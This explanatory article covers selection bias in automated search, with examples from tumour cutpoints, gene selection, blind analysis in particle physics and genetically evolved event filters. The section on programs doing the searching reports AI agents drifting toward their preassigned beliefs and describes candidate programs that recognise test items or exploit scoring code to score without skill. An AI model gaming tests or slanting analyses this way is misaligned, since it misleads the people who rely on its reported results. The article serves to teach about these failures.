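# Selection bias and overfitting when automated search chooses filters, thresholds or evaluation criteria

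## Why the best result of a search looks better than it is

When someone tries many versions of a rule on one set of data and keeps the version with the best score, that score usually overstates how well the rule will do on new data. Selection bias is the amount by which the winner's measured score exceeds its true score because the search picked it for that score. The problem is older than computers, but automated search has made it much easier to run into.

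The rule may be a filter, which determines what to keep, such as which particle collisions to study, which documents to train a language model on, or which trades to make. It may be a threshold inside a filter, such as "keep events above 10" (physicists call this a cut). Or it may be an evaluation criterion used to judge candidates, such as a metric, a benchmark, or the set of test cases behind a score. A search is any procedure that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best. A doctor with a spreadsheet can run one, as can an evolutionary algorithm or an AI agent that writes its own code.

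### Luck, overfitting and leakage

Suppose an engineer tries a few hundred versions of a spam filter on the same 400 labelled messages and keeps the most accurate one. Its score can be too high for three reasons, which need different remedies.

One reason is luck. Any score measured on a finite sample contains noise, so a filter that is right 90% of the time in the long run will get 92% on some samples of 400 messages and 88% on others. When the engineer picks the version with the highest score, it tends to be one whose score was raised by noise. This happens even if the engineer wrote down all the versions beforehand and adjusted none of them to fit the messages.

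A filter overfits when it relies on patterns in the 400 messages that do not hold for other mail. If three of the spam messages happen to mention a garden centre, a rule that blocks any message mentioning one raises the score by a few points. A search that builds each new version on the last winner will keep that rule and add others like it. The score is then too high, and the filter itself is worse because it blocks mail that garden centres send to their customers.

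Leakage occurs when the search or the candidate receives information that would not be available in real use or should have stayed hidden. For example, labelling software might add a header line to every message that an employee marks as spam. A filter that reads the header will look almost perfect on these messages, and also on 400 fresh ones if they went through the same software. Fresh data expose luck and overfitting, but they may not expose leakage.

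The categories overlap, because choosing between candidates by their scores on the final test data counts as leakage, and it inflates the best score through luck and overfitting.

### How much luck is worth

A short calculation gives the size of the luck. Take N candidates with no skill at all, and let each measured score be the true value plus independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that one candidate's noise exceeds a height t is at most e^(−t²/2σ²). Among N candidates, the expected number above t is therefore at most N·e^(−t²/2σ²), which falls to one at

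t = σ√(2 ln N).

So the best of the N scores should lie near that height, usually a little below it. The best score's average cannot exceed that height, even when the candidates are not independent. For any positive λ, e^(λ × best noise) is no larger than the sum of e^(λ × noise) over all the candidates, and that sum averages N·e^(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average best noise is at most (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2, and setting λ = √(2 ln N)/σ reduces this bound to σ√(2 ln N).

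Suppose 100 classifiers answer a test of 400 yes-or-no items by tossing a coin for each item. Each classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, and the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The best of the 100 will score about 56%, and the best of 10,000 such classifiers will score about 60%.

| Coin-tossing classifiers tried | Average score of the best | Upper estimate from σ√(2 ln N) |
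|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | 58.1% | 59.3% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 62.2% | 63.1% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 adds only a little over three points. Enlarging the test also reduces the bias slowly, since halving it takes four times as many test items.

Testing the winner on separate data removes the selection bias. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which a researcher tries K trading strategies on pure noise and keeps the one with the most extreme test statistic. That statistic grew roughly as √(log K). On separate data, the winner's statistic stayed near 0.80 however many strategies the researcher had tried. This is the average size for any fixed strategy without skill.

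Real candidates are less independent than coins. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program, Orcetra, which tries machine-learning models on a table of data and keeps the best. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while the two established systems it was compared with used the test data only once. On the classification datasets where Zhang and Zhao could compare selection with and without the test data within the same search, selecting on the test data raised the reported accuracy by 0.27 points on average, whereas the formula had allowed for 1.30. All the candidates were scored on the same test rows, so a draw of easy rows raised every score together and gave no candidate an edge over the others. Part of the gap also arises because Zhang and Zhao compared the winner with an already well-chosen candidate rather than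 an average one. The bias was zero on two thirds of the datasets and reached 3.25 points on one.

The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and a winning margin below it deserves suspicion. Not every large drop after an audit is due to selection bias, however. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3% on the datasets that Zhang and Zhao re-ran under stricter rules, but selection on test data explained only 4.8 percentage points of the drop. Most of the rest occurred because Orcetra had been exceeding its time limit.

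Random seeds, the numbers that start off a program's random choices, come closest to the coin-tossing case. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much a researcher gains in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by reporting the best of several seeds instead of the average. For random forests, which average many randomly grown decision trees, the gain rose from 0.012 with 5 seeds to 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression gained nothing because it gives the same model whatever the seed. In another of Roth's experiments, the gain from the best of ten seeds fell from 0.137 on samples of 50 rows to 0.005 on samples of 10,000, as expected if the gain is noise.

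Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 on average compared with taking one at random, and much of that gain remained on large datasets. Roth attributes the remaining gain to some configurations really being better than others. A search can therefore find a real improvement and still overstate its size.

### The "optimal" cutpoint of a tumour marker

Cancer researchers often measure some substance in a tumour and ask whether patients with a high level relapse or die sooner. To draw two survival curves they need a threshold between "high" and "low". Many found it by search. As Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes the method, the researcher takes each observed value of the marker in turn as the cutpoint, splits the patients there, tests whether the two groups differ in survival, and reports the cutpoint with the lowest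 P-value. (A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the marker had no bearing on survival. By convention a result below 0.05 counts as significant, so a useless marker should pass 5% of the time.)

Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, calculated how much searching for the best cutpoint raises that 5% false-positive rate. Altman's summary puts the resulting rate at around 40%, and says a reported P of 0.002 corresponds to a genuine 0.05. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would also give 40%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. A study usually offers far more than ten cutpoints, but neighbouring ones split the patients almost identically, so each adds little to the chance of a false positive.

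Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, showed this with data from 109 women with breast cancer. Their marker was the share of tumour cells copying their DNA. The search chose a cutpoint of 10.7%, with P = 0.007 and more than twice the risk for patients above it. When they shuffled the marker values among the patients, which destroys any true connection to risk, and repeated the search a hundred times, it found a "significant" cutpoint 44 times.

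A correction exists for this kind of search. If z is the test statistic that matches the smallest P-value, φ the height of the normal curve, and ε the fraction of patients at each end whose values the search may not use as cutpoints, the corrected value is

P = φ(z)·(z − 1/z)·ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z.

With the correction, Holländer and colleagues got significant results from 5 of the hundred shuffled datasets, which matches the nominal 5% rate. The real study's P value rose from 0.007 to 0.123. The effect size also needs correcting, because the best cutpoint overstated the relative risk by about 10% in simulations by Faraggi and Simon (1996, *A simulation study of cross-validation*).

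Researchers can easily avoid this method by splitting at the median or into three groups of equal size. These splits are sound because they can be specified without looking at the data, as Altman (1991) pointed out in *Categorising continuous variables*. The fault is still easy to reproduce, and *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* does so deliberately with a brain-tumour marker that showed no association with survival on its continuous scale. In one group of patients, the chosen cutpoint gave P = 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction. In another group, the search selected a cutpoint that made the marker look protective.

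### Genes chosen before the test

In the second example, the researchers tested their rules on held-out samples, but the results were still biased. Around 2000, several teams reported near-zero error rates when they used the activity of two or three genes to tell tumours from healthy tissue, or one leukaemia from another. They had thousands of genes to choose from and well under a hundred tissue samples.

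With so few samples, researchers rely on cross-validation. They divide the samples into ten parts, for example, train the rule on nine, test it on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. The teams in these studies mistakenly picked the genes using all the samples before cross-validating, so each held-out part had already influenced which genes the rule would use.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, repeated the analyses but selected the genes afresh from the training samples in each round of cross-validation. On the colon data (62 samples, 2,000 genes), the error rose from 6.5% with three genes to about 15%. On the leukaemia data, it rose from zero to about 5%. They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples so that the genes carried no information about them. A rule with 128 genes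 still had an average error close to zero when the genes were selected before cross-validation. Selecting them within each round gave an error between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing achieves.

The same principle covers any other choice, such as a threshold or the number of genes to keep. In nested cross-validation, as *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* describes it, an outer split holds out one part of the data, all choices are made by a second cross-validation on the remaining parts, and the result is then tested on the held-out part. Each outer round may end with different genes, so the final figure describes the selection procedure and not the particular rule that someone will use, a distinction that *BRIDGE* (2026) draws in its review of these methods.

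The practice continued after the remedy was published. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls the bias well known but lists a fair number of later papers that contain it. Its effect depends on the shape of the data. Roth found that it was negligible on typical tables, with a few columns and many rows, but that it inflated AUC by an average of 0.018 on 49 datasets with many columns for their size.

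### Searching without meaning to

This bias can arise without bad faith, and even without many tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care, and Republicans when they concern the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher could explain that men might be more ideological. If it appears only among women, the explanation could be that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to treat independents and which scores on a seven-point scale count as Democrat. The researcher makes each of these choices sensibly after looking at the data, and runs only one test.

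A researcher who runs only one test still has too high a chance of a false positive if the data influenced the choice of test. A P-value describes how often a result this strong would appear if the study were repeated on fresh data with no real effect, and on fresh data this researcher would have made other choices and run a different test. Gelman and Loken distinguish this from "fishing", where the researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which they think is uncommon. The usual defence, that there was only one analysis, rules out fishing but doesn't show that the choice of analysis was independent of the data. Showing that would take evidence that the researcher fixed the details before seeing the data. Gelman and Loken admit that it is awkward to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw.

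The best-of-N calculation is hard to apply because N has to include the analyses that the researcher would have run, and nobody has a list of those.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Researchers can fix their choices in advance, most formally through preregistration, a dated public commitment to hypotheses, data, criteria and analysis before anyone can see the results. This keeps them from adjusting those choices to fit the results, but it doesn't cover choices that nobody thought to write down.

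Researchers can use blinding, which hides the data or the result that could bias a choice until that choice is frozen. They then unblind by looking at what was hidden. Particle physicists, for example, tune their cuts while the region where a new particle would appear stays hidden. Blinding also protects decisions that nobody listed, because people cannot adjust those decisions to favour a result they have not seen.

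Another approach is to judge the result of the search on a holdout, a set of data or test cases kept out of the search. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a strict form for a system that divides its cases into groups and gives each group its own threshold. The system uses one part of the data to produce eight candidate groupings and a second part to pick the best. It then sets starting thresholds on both parts together and uses independent data to determine which thresholds pass. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each stage, so the extra split is worthwhile only if the bias it removes outweighs the loss of precision. A holdout also becomes less reliable once its results have shaped the next candidate (adaptive reuse), because it is then part of the search.

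The last approach is to correct for the number of trials, which works only if they are counted honestly. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so a researcher who ran 20 tests needs P below 0.0025. The cutpoint formula above is more precise for one particular search, and finance has the deflated Sharpe ratio for trading strategies. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features* reviewed attempts to predict patients' outcomes from patterns in medical scans. From the number of hypotheses each study had tested, it estimated that the average probability of a false positive was 76%, and no result that the reviewers were able to correct stayed significant.

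### When a program does the searching

Automation first of all increases the number of trials in a search. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave datasets to AI agents, language models that write and run their own analysis code. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Luck inflates the best result in the same way whether a person or a program proposes the candidates. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the same square-root-of-log formula for forecasting rules and extends the warning to pipelines in which language models propose the rules. It adds that neighbouring points in a time series move together, so the noise is larger than it would be with the same number of independent points.

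An analysis also rests on a long chain of defensible decisions that are "rarely enumerated" (*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026), and an agent now makes many of them itself. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. The agents reported opposing results, even after the researchers had shuffled the data so that there was nothing to find, though the gap was then smaller. The two groups hardly differed in the first round of modelling, but they drifted apart as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next.

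Reading the finished reports would not have revealed this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a smaller sample. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, got a similar split on vitamin D and depression, but they used only two agents and told them explicitly what to find. The result of Miao and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence. Agents have one advantage over human analysts, which is that their logs can record every model they fit, so the number of trials can be recovered if someone keeps the logs.

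The third change is that a candidate can itself be a program. A cutpoint is a number and applies the same rule to every patient, but a program can behave one way on the test and another way elsewhere. It can look up stored answers, recognise the test cases, or exploit a fault in the scoring code. The calculation with σ and N assumed that only luck could inflate a candidate's score, and it put a ceiling on that inflation. A program that recognises the 400 items can score 100% with no skill, and one that exploits the scoring code will do just as well on 400 new items if the same code marks them.

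## The hidden signal box in particle physics

Particle physicists have a detailed routine for choosing a filter before anyone sees how it affects the result. Their detectors record millions or billions of events, each a collision or the decay of a particle. Nearly all are background, ordinary processes that can resemble the one the physicists are looking for. The physicists filter the events with a series of cuts, count those that remain, and compare the count with the number expected from background alone.

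An analyst who watches that count while adjusting the cuts can create a false signal. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, give an example with 2,500 background events and ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them, leaving about 872. If the analyst's chosen values happen to keep 1% too many events at each cut, the excess compounds to about 10%, or 91 events. A count of 872 normally varies by about √872 ≈ 30, so the excess looks like a signal of three standard deviations. Klein and Roodman add that a bias of 1% in every cut requires either hard work or an initial upward fluctuation.

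An analyst can also erase a signal, especially when there are only a few events and someone can inspect each one. Konaka, in *KL → π0νν̄ at the AGS (E926)*, considers cuts that each keep 99% of real signal events. If someone tries 100 of them on one real event, the chance that at least one removes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%, assuming the cuts are independent. As with Gelman and Loken's forking paths, nobody can count the trials when a physicist studies a picture of an event, so Konaka advises avoiding such procedures altogether.

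### A search for a forbidden decay

The standard example is a search for a forbidden decay of the long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, does not allow it to decay into just a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and an electron, so even one such decay would mean new physics. Around 1990, experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory used a hidden signal box to look for this decay, with a sensitivity of about one decay in 10¹¹, and found none. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, knows of no earlier use of the method.

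Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues describe the procedure for the successor experiment, E871, in *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*. They plotted each event by the mass calculated from the muon and electron's combined energy and momentum, and by the pair's total sideways momentum. If a kaon decays into only a muon and an electron, the calculated mass equals the kaon's, about 498 MeV, and the sideways momenta cancel, so real decays should cluster in one small area of the plot. The main background is a common decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion is mistaken for a muon. The neutrino carries away some of the energy, so the calculated mass stays below 489.3 MeV unless the detector mismeasures something.

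The team then worked in this order:

1. They hid all events with a mass between 490 and 505 MeV and a squared sideways momentum below 100 (MeV/c)². This box was larger than the area in which they would finally count signal events.
2. They compared the events around the box, in regions that physicists call sidebands, with a simulation. The worst background came from low-energy electrons that scattered off material at the front of the detector. They expected about one such event in the signal region and added cuts against it.
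3. They varied the cuts and the edges of the signal region together, to keep as much simulated signal as possible while holding the main background to 0.1 expected events. Reducing it by another factor of ten would have cost half the signal.
4. They froze these choices and analysed all the data, including the box.

The signal region contained no events. If the expected number of signal events were 2.3, the probability of seeing none would be e^(−2.3), or 10%. From this, the team concluded with 90% confidence that fewer than 4.7 kaons in 10¹² decay this way.

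The box was larger than the signal region, so the team could still move the region's edges before opening the box. The part of the box outside the signal region also let them test the background estimate on events that nobody had used for tuning. According to *Quark Mixing Matrix Studies and Lepton Flavor Violation Searches*, the number of events in the box agreed with the simulation. A hidden box can also contain a discovery. The E871 team looked for kaons decaying into an electron and a positron, expecting 0.17 background events, and found four candidates. *First Observation of the Rare Decay Mode K-long → e+ e-* reports this as the first sighting of that decay.

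### Letting an optimiser choose the cuts

Blinding restricts what a search can use as a score, but not how many cuts it may try. For each candidate set of cuts, an optimiser estimates the expected signal S from simulation and the expected background B from simulation and sidebands, then keeps the set with the best expected significance. The events in the box never enter the score, so their fluctuations cannot favour any candidate. This also holds for event filters that are evolved or trained on data.

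The obvious score is S/√B, the expected signal divided by the normal variation of the background. Punzi, in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*, shows that it fails when B is small. It prefers cuts that leave 0.1 signal events on a background of 0.00001 (a score of 32) to cuts that leave 10 signal events on a background of 1 (a score of 10), although the first experiment would most likely see nothing at all. Punzi proposes instead

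ε / (a/2 + √B),

where ε is the fraction of signal events that the cuts keep and a is the number of standard deviations required for a discovery. With a = 3, and S in place of ε, the two scores become 0.07 and 4. The best cuts under this formula do not depend on how common the new process is, which nobody knows in advance. *Search for New Particles Leading to Z+jets Final States in pp̄ Collisions* (2007) used exactly this score, S/(1.5 + √B). Physicists who expect to find nothing can instead minimise the average upper limit they would report if no signal existed, as *Limits, discovery and cut optimization for a Poisson process* (2009) describes.

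An optimiser can still overfit the background sample. If it picks cuts that happen to remove the last few events in that sample, B comes out too low, and an ordinary event in the box will look like a discovery. Konaka describes how another Brookhaven experiment, E787, addressed this. The team split the background sample in two, tuned the cuts on one part, and measured how much background survived on the other. This takes a large sample of a background that the cuts are meant to eliminate. The team got one by using two independent cuts against each background. They relaxed one cut so that many background events passed, then used those events to measure how well the other cut worked. Klein and Roodman report that the team tuned on a third of the events and measured on the remaining two thirds.

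### Hiding a number, or most of the data

Hiding a signal box does not work when the result is a precise number drawn from millions of events. In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, using a calculation that depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked the machinist to make the angle close to 340° but not exactly that, and measured it only after completing the rest of the analysis, so he could not calculate the exact ratio until then.

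Physicists now do the same in software. The KTeV team measured a small quantity that describes an asymmetry between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, on which two earlier experiments disagreed. Their fitting program displayed only

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C,

where the computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and showed the team neither. The analysts could see that a correction moved the result, but they could not tell whether it had moved towards the value they expected. They had to reveal the sign early to work out some of the uncertainties, but they removed C only a week before they announced the result. Two groups in one collaboration can start with different constants, then switch to a shared one and compare their answers while both remain blind.

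Counts are harder to disguise. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory team was counting neutrons released by neutrinos from the Sun. To hide the true count from themselves, the team members included an unknown number of extra neutrons made by cosmic rays and removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. They reversed both steps shortly before publication.

A simpler method is to tune the cuts on a small random fraction of the data, then freeze them and apply them to the rest. In a search for gravitational-wave bursts, the LIGO team tuned on 10% of the data and then discarded that part. But a small sample provides little information about rare backgrounds. If 10% of the data contains no background events, the other 90% could still contain up to about 20 (at 90% confidence). A larger sample brings the bias back, and Klein and Roodman recommend leaving the tuning sample out of the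 final result if it exceeds about 30% of the data.

### Evidence that physicists were biased

The examples so far involve people who want a discovery or a strong limit. In measurements, the more common bias is towards the expected answer. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes a physicist who looks for a bug when a result disagrees with theory, usually finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Even if every fix is correct, stopping at that point biases the result, because bugs that happen to push it towards the accepted value stay in.

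Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were off by about 17 km/s in the same direction. Klein and Roodman collected published measurements of four particle properties, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each measurement with the average published at the time and with the modern value, using χ², the sum of squared differences in units of the stated uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right, χ² should be about 83 for this collection. The measurements agreed better with the earlier averages (χ² = 131) than with the modern values (χ² = 250).

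Other sets of results agree with each other too well. Roodman cites measurements of the relative lifetimes of B mesons, for which χ² was 4.5 when about 13 was expected. Agreement that close should occur 1.5% of the time. Barlow says precise tests of the Standard Model at two electron–positron colliders, LEP and SLC, also agreed "far too well".

This evidence is circumstantial. Experiments that share a technique also share its errors, and Klein and Roodman admit that they selected their four histories. Results also appear to agree too closely when physicists overstate their uncertainties, and Barlow complains that many do so and call it being conservative. The main argument for blinding is that physicists cannot measure this bias afterwards and subtract it, as they do with other errors.

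### Four events that should not have been there

KOTO, an experiment in Japan, looks for kaons that decay into a neutral pion and two neutrinos, a decay the Standard Model predicts for about 3 kaons in 10¹¹. *Search for rare kaon decays at the J-PARC KOTO experiment* (Shiomi, 2021) reports that the team expected 0.05 background events before opening the box on its 2016–2018 data. The Standard Model's rate would have added about 0.04 signal events. The team opened the box in August 2019 and found four events.

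If the background estimate of 0.05 events was right, background alone would produce four or more events about once in four million tries. That probability is just below 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the P-value threshold for a discovery in particle physics that Junk and Lyons (2021) give in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*. But the estimate was uncertain, and it left out several backgrounds for which the team had only upper limits.

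Ahn, Beckford and colleagues (2020), in *Study of the KL → π0νν̄ Decay at the J-PARC KOTO Experiment*, report that they found a wrong timing setting, reprocessed the data without changing the cuts, and were left with three events. They then found two backgrounds that nobody had considered: charged kaons in the beam, and neutral kaons that had strayed from its centre. These raised the expected background to 1.22 events, so the chance of seeing three or more from background alone was 13%.

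The expected background rose 24-fold after the team knew it had too many events, and they would have had much less reason to look for new backgrounds if the box had been empty. This resembles Barlow's bug hunt. However, the new estimate came from data other than the three events. The team measured the charged kaons in a special run in 2020 and checked the simulation on a sample rich in charged kaons, which gave 27 events where they expected 26. The 2021 data gave stronger support. *Search for the KL → π0νν̄ Decay at the J-PARC KOTO Experiment* reports that the team found no events in those data, with new counters and an expected background of 0.25.

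Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. If the team forgot a cut, it can keep the unwanted events and accept a weaker limit, or apply the cut late and work out how that affects the statistics. Klein and Roodman advise choosing between these options before opening the box and stating in the paper what changed afterwards. The BaBar collaboration in California lets a team unblind only when a wider group or a review committee is satisfied with the analysis. According to Porter, in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, BaBar teams may hide the data again and retune the cuts when more data arrive, but they then stop calling the result blind. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, doubts that any single team would publish a surprising discovery without further checks on the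 opened data, and asks authors to state how strict their blinding was.

### What blinding costs, and where it fails

Blind analysis can make a result look worse. KOTO's 2016–2018 data were 1.8 times as sensitive as its 2015 data but gave a weaker upper limit (4.9 × 10⁻⁹ against 3.0 × 10⁻⁹) because the three events had to stay in the analysis. Blind analysis also takes longer, though Klein and Roodman attribute the delay in their examples to analysts checking their work more carefully before unblinding.

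A team may also miss an obvious signal. Klein and Roodman pass on a story from the physicist Burt Richter, who was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had put its rate below about one in a million, so Richter's team concentrated on reducing background. Then physicists at CERN reported a rate of around one in 10,000. Richter looked again and saw a signal clear enough to have been found on the first day. Letting the team explore a small part of the data would have prevented this.

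Physicists can't use a hidden box if they don't know where the signal would be. A new particle usually appears as a bump in a plot of masses, so they need to know its approximate mass to place the box. Searches for particles of unknown mass are also especially prone to false alarms. Konaka points out that a mass range 300 times as wide as the expected bump should produce about one three-standard-deviation bump by chance. BaBar physicists discovered the D_sJ(2317) particle without blinding, but Porter warns that similar open searches have misled many people.

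Chekanov adds that data from the Large Hadron Collider can be precise to a few parts in a thousand, while theory predicts some backgrounds only to a few per cent. A mismatch between the two in the box would then be weak evidence of new particles. For these searches, Chekanov would let physicists look at the data directly if they use standard selections set by colleagues outside the search and check any bump thoroughly. Because the searchers can't tune these selections, this keeps some of the protection that hiding the box provides.

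A second dataset can restore the protection lost by looking at the first. Data collected up to the end of 2011 showed hints of a bump near 125 GeV, where the Higgs boson might be. Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts* recounts that when more data arrived, physicists knew which region to hide and fixed their selections before looking there.

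## Event filters that are evolved or learned

In the kaon searches, physicists chose the form of each cut, and an optimiser could only adjust its numerical values. An evolutionary algorithm can construct the whole filter, and may try a million candidates, most of which no physicist looks at.

### A filter bred from arithmetic

In 2005 the FOCUS collaboration at Fermilab used such an algorithm to study a rare decay of the D⁺ meson, a particle that contains a charm quark. One common decay produces a negative kaon and two positive pions. The rare decay, which produces a positive kaon, a positive pion and a negative pion, happens about once for every 130 of these. The team wanted to measure the ratio of the two rates. Its starting sample contained about 253,000 of the common decays, but the background completely hid the rare ones.

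Link, Yager and colleagues describe the method, genetic programming, in *Application of Genetic Programming to High Energy Physics Event Selection*. Each candidate is a small program structured as a tree. The leaves are constants or measured properties of an event, and each fork is an operation on the values below it. For example, the tree for (p × p) − (p + 40) has a minus sign at the top, a multiplication on one branch and an addition on the other. The filter keeps an event if the program returns a number above zero. The team supplied 21 operations, including sine, logarithm and "if", and 34 variables and constants. Some variables were hints too weak to use as cuts, such as signs of a second charm particle elsewhere in the event.

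The run began with random trees, and those with better scores were more likely to become parents. Crossover, in which two parents swap randomly chosen branches, produced 85% of each new generation. Another 10% were copies, and 5% were mutations, in which a random new branch replaces an old one. Twenty populations of 1,500 programs evolved for 40 generations, and every second generation each population sent copies of its five best programs to all the others. The run therefore involved about 1.2 million evaluations, not counting the shorter runs that the team used to choose the settings.

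The best program in the random first generation had five nodes (operations, variables or constants). It required the collision to be inside the target and the decay to be outside any material, a rule that FOCUS physicists would have recognised. The final program combined 11 physical variables. Link and colleagues say that the method can give correct results even if they don't understand exactly how.

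### How FOCUS scored the programs

If a filter keeps S signal events and B background events, the relative error on the signal count is √(S + B)/S. The search minimised a modified square of this:

score = (S_pred + B) / S_common² × 10,000 × (1 + 0.005 × number of nodes).

S_common is the number of common decays that the filter keeps, S_pred is the predicted number of rare ones, and B is the estimated background to the rare decay. The factor of 10,000 only sets the scale.

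The score uses an estimate of the number of rare decays, which the team calculated by multiplying the number of common decays by a published value of the ratio, 0.75%. With so few signal events and so many possible programs, a search that tried to maximise the observed number of rare decays would almost certainly have picked out upward fluctuations. The estimate works if a filter keeps the same fraction of both decays, which is plausible because they look nearly alike in the detector. In simulation, the initial cuts and the final program together kept 1.43% of the common decays and 1.41% of the rare ones. The team did not use simulation for the score because the simulation left out backgrounds without charm and might have been wrong for some of the combinations of variables that programs could try.

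The team also masked the signal window when estimating B. They fitted a straight line to the mass spectrum on either side of the D⁺ mass, ignoring events within two standard deviations of it. Without the mask, the rare decays would have counted as background, and the search could have improved its score by removing them. This is the opposite of the error that the hidden box prevented in the kaon experiments, where people might have favoured a signal. Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms*, similarly warn that real signals left in a noise recording can make a filter look less sensitive than it is.

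A program could still lower B by removing background events that happened to share some irrelevant feature. The penalty of 0.5% per node was meant to discourage this, since a new branch had to improve the rest of the score by about half a per cent for every node it added. It also gave the shorter of two equivalent programs the better score. Link and colleagues call the size of the penalty arbitrary. The average program was still growing when the run ended.

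The search used only even-numbered events, so the team could check for overfitting on the odd-numbered ones. A filter received a very poor score if it kept fewer than 500 events or lost the clear signal of the common decay. This prevented filters from scoring well by rejecting nearly everything, which Punzi showed can happen with S/√B.

### What the evolved filter found

The final program kept a quarter of the common decays and cut the background to the rare decay by a factor of more than 150. The team counted 466 ± 36 rare decays, compared with 189 ± 24 in its earlier standard analysis. The relative error fell from 13% to 8%, but Link and colleagues caution that the standard analysis had not been optimised for the same quantity.

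The ratio was 0.76 ± 0.06%, close to the published value of 0.75 ± 0.16%. This agreement is weak evidence that the filter was unbiased. The published value was part of the score, though it affected only the relative weight of signal and background, because the programs had no access to the number of rare decays they kept. The published value was also so uncertain that any result between about 0.6% and 0.9% would have agreed with it.

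Comparing the two halves of the data is more informative. The filter kept 31,250 ± 180 common decays in the half used for evolution and 31,200 ± 180 in the other half. However, the common signal was large and hard to overfit. Overfitting would mainly have made the background to the rare decay too low in the half used for evolution. Link and colleagues plot this background for both halves and find it nearly identical, but they give no numbers.

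The final count of 466 pools both halves, so the odd-numbered events were a check, not a true holdout. Counting only those events would have increased the error on the ratio by a factor of √2, to about 0.085%, which is no better than the 0.08% statistical error of the standard analysis. The team also evolved a second filter on the odd-numbered events, so it could have applied each filter only to the half not used to evolve it. That would have used all the data without letting any event influence its own selection.

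The second filter came from one of three reruns. Another rerun used a different random seed, and the third stopped after 10 generations. All three found a clear signal, but their best programs classified up to 20% of events differently from the main filter. The main filter also had the best (lowest) score, 0.123 against 0.148 for both of the other full-length runs. One extra seed is not enough to tell how much of that lead was luck, or how much the measured ratio would vary over many runs.

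Cavaglià, Gaudio and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the background of gravitational-wave searches for core collapse supernovae*, evolved filters to separate the signals of exploding stars from noise in a single detector. They ran the evolution 200 times on each dataset and kept a third of the data for blind validation. In one dataset, the filters removed 96.2% of the noise events on average and lost 3.6% of the signals. Combining the results of the runs avoids having to select one of them. When an event counted as noise only if at least 60% of the runs rejected it, the combined filter still removed over 95% of the noise and lost about 3% of the signals.

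### Program size as a limit on overfitting

For 1.2 million candidates, the formula σ√(2 ln N) implies that luck raises the best candidate's score by at most 5.3 standard deviations on average. But each generation depends on the previous generation's scores, so different data would have led to different programs. As with Gelman and Loken's forking paths, this means nobody can say what N should be.

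In *PhysicsGP*, Cranmer and Bowman avoid counting trials by using a bound that covers every program of a given kind, whether or not the search tries it. Their system evolves programs that filter events in simulated Higgs boson searches. Each program consists of one or more arithmetic expressions and keeps an event if the values of all of them lie between −1 and 1.

The bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, h, which measures how flexible a family of filters is. It is the largest number of events for which the family can reproduce every possible labelling as signal or background, for at least one arrangement of those events. Straight lines in a plane have h = 3: they can divide three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. A family with h far below the size of the training sample cannot simply memorise the sample. With l training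 events, the following holds for every filter in the family at once, with probability at least 1 − η:

true error ≤ measured error + √{[h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / l},

where the error is the share of events that the filter misclassifies.

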